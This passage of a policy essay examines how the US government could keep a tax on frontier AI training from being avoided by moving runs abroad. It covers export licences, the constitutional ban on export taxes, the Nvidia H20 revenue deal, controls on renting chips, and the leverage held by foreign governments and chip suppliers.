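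This second argument is weakened by the fact that a run in Texas may be just as dangerous. If BIS let the same developer train there once it had paid the tax, the decision would depend on payment rather than danger. A licence policy based on safety would be easier to defend. For example, BIS could refuse chips for foreign sites with poor security or no outside testing, and approve them for sites with good security and outside testing, whether or not the developer saved tax.

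The government's earlier reasoning would help a company that sued. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2025 that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep the country's lead in AI. Government lawyers would have to explain why such clusters had become a threat after Congress passed a tax.

### Charging for permission

A simpler policy would be to let developers leave if they pay for each export licence, at a price equal to the tax they would avoid. There are two legal obstacles. The Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Congress could repeal that ban, but not the Constitution's rule that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

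The government has already come close to breaking both. In July 2025 it announced that Nvidia could again sell its H20 chip to China and that AMD could sell a similar one, but it held back the licences. On August 6, Nvidia's chief executive and Trump agreed that the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales, and the Commerce Department approved the licences two days later. AMD accepted the same terms. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

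The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, argues that this was in effect an export tax. Neither the companies nor the administration called it one, and they may have hoped to avoid the ban by implying that the payments were voluntary. The Tax Policy Center doubts that the payments were voluntary if the companies couldn't get licences without agreeing to pay.

A deal like this may survive because the companies that pay have little reason to sue. Nvidia preferred keeping 85% of its Chinese revenue to having none. A developer trying to avoid a tax would have more reason to sue, because it could win the right to send its chips abroad without paying. A general charge on thousands of shipments would also be harder to present as voluntary than an agreement with two companies.

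If such a charge were legal, it could be large enough to matter. The Carnegie model's 100-megawatt site needs about $4.5 billion of computing equipment. A 15% charge on that equipment would cost $675 million, which would cancel out the saving from avoiding a levy of about 4% of revenue:

$675 million ÷ $170 million per 1% ≈ 4%

The owner would pay the charge again when it replaced the chips, so over the life of the site the payments would offset an even higher levy.

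The constitutional ban on export taxes still lets Congress forbid exports, so the government can refuse to let a chip leave the country but can't sell permission to export it. The ban also refers to goods exported from a state. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, and one shipped directly from there to Norway never leaves an American state. Congress might therefore be able to tax an American company on that shipment, though the company would surely contest the tax.

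The government could also get around the ban by taxing chips as they enter the country, as it already does with H200s that it routes through the United States on their way to China. It could require chips going to Finland to take the same route. A court might decide that a tariff on goods that enter only to leave again is in effect an export tax.

Taxing the training itself avoids most of these problems. Congress can tax American companies on what they do abroad, and a tax on a training run in Finland isn't a tax on an exported article. Officials could then use licences and shipping reports to help find the foreign sites, which is much easier to justify than refusing exports to allies.

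### Closing the rental route

Export licences are least effective at stopping developers that rent chips, but BIS already restricts some of them through its November limit on data centres that serve Chinese companies. The limit applies even to chips already installed.

BIS could write a similar rule for frontier training by American developers. A company in Malaysia would then need a licence before it could rent 100,000 chips to OpenAI for a training run. BIS would need a much higher threshold than the 12 million TPP it uses for Chinese customers, or the rule would also cover ordinary research and inference.

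Using licences this way would reverse current policy, since the November rule favours American companies in Malaysia over local ones. The security case would also be weaker, because BIS justified the Chinese limit by citing weapons development and cyber-espionage. Landlords would have to find out whether a customer was training or answering users' questions, and Tang and Tran have warned that this would mean monitoring customers' work.

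Licences can reach foreign developers better than a tax can. If a French company stopped renting chips in Texas and built its own site near Paris, Congress would struggle to tax what it did in France, but BIS could deny it licences for new American chips. France would probably treat a denial as a hostile act, since the company would only be moving its work to its own country.

### When another government levies the tax

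All of this assumes that the government with the tax also controls the chips. That is true only of the US federal government:

| Government that taxes training | Its power over new AI chips | Likely destinations for training |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Worldwide, through export licences | Allies and the Gulf |
| European Union or United Kingdom | Mostly limited to goods leaving its own territory | United States |
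| A US state | None over exports | Other US states |
| China | Over its own chips | Few, because US rules restrict Chinese companies abroad |

Training would probably move abroad more easily under a European tax than under an American one. European developers could train in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing and needs no permission from BIS to receive more. Based on the Federal Reserve's July 2025 totals, American sites would need only about 6% more capacity to take all of the EU's work. By contrast, the permitted hosts could absorb perhaps 7% of American developers' frontier training in the first year of a US tax.

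Europe could ask Washington to refuse chips to companies that left to avoid a tax, but the Trump administration wants data centres to come to the United States. A European government would do better to tax models sold to its residents, because a developer can't avoid that tax by training abroad.

A single US state has even less control, because it can't regulate exports and the Constitution limits its power to obstruct trade with other states. A developer that wanted to avoid a Californian tax could use a data centre in Texas or Indiana, where the country's largest clusters are already running. Export controls would matter only if the developer wanted to move abroad.

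China is in the opposite position. If Beijing taxed frontier training, the US limits on what Chinese companies can buy or rent abroad would help to stop them from moving training overseas to avoid the tax, although nobody designed the limits for that.

### The suppliers' leverage

Four other governments oversee parts of the supply chain that Nvidia can't easily replace. Companies in the Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking tools, South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and nearly all advanced AI chips come from Taiwan.

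Taiwan is in the best position to influence where finished chips go, because it could require an export permit for each shipment and refuse some destinations. South Korea could restrict memory exports, but most of that memory goes to Taiwan for packaging before anyone knows which data centre will receive it. So South Korea would have to make TSMC or Nvidia promise to keep the finished chips out of certain countries. Dutch and Japanese controls are even less direct. Refusing to ship chipmaking machines could reduce the world's supply of chips in later years, but it couldn't stop a developer from moving a training run next month.

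None of the four could easily use this power to support its own tax. If the Netherlands joined an EU tax and training moved to Texas, the Dutch government would have to threaten the chip supply of the United States, its main military ally. Taiwan depends even more on American protection. Their leverage is more useful for resisting an American policy than for influencing where training happens. For example, the four could make their cooperation on controls against China conditional on an exemption from any new licence requirement.

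Allied governments have objected to broad controls before, and their protests contributed to the failure of the Diffusion Rule, even though it let the closest allies buy chips almost freely. A rule that stopped American companies from building in those countries would also deprive those countries of investment. Tom's Hardware argues that charging allies more for access encourages them to look for other suppliers. They have few alternatives for now, since Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand in China, but a policy that lasted into the 2030s might give them time to find some.

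The United States could reduce this resistance by exempting countries that tax frontier training at a similar rate. If Canada had such a tax, training that moved there would not be leakage, and Canada would collect the revenue. The Diffusion Rule offers a model, because it could double a country's chip allowance if the government gave security assurances. Countries would have a good reason to join if they could earn tax revenue and keep easy access to Nvidia's chips, but they would have to give up the chance to attract developers with a lower rate.
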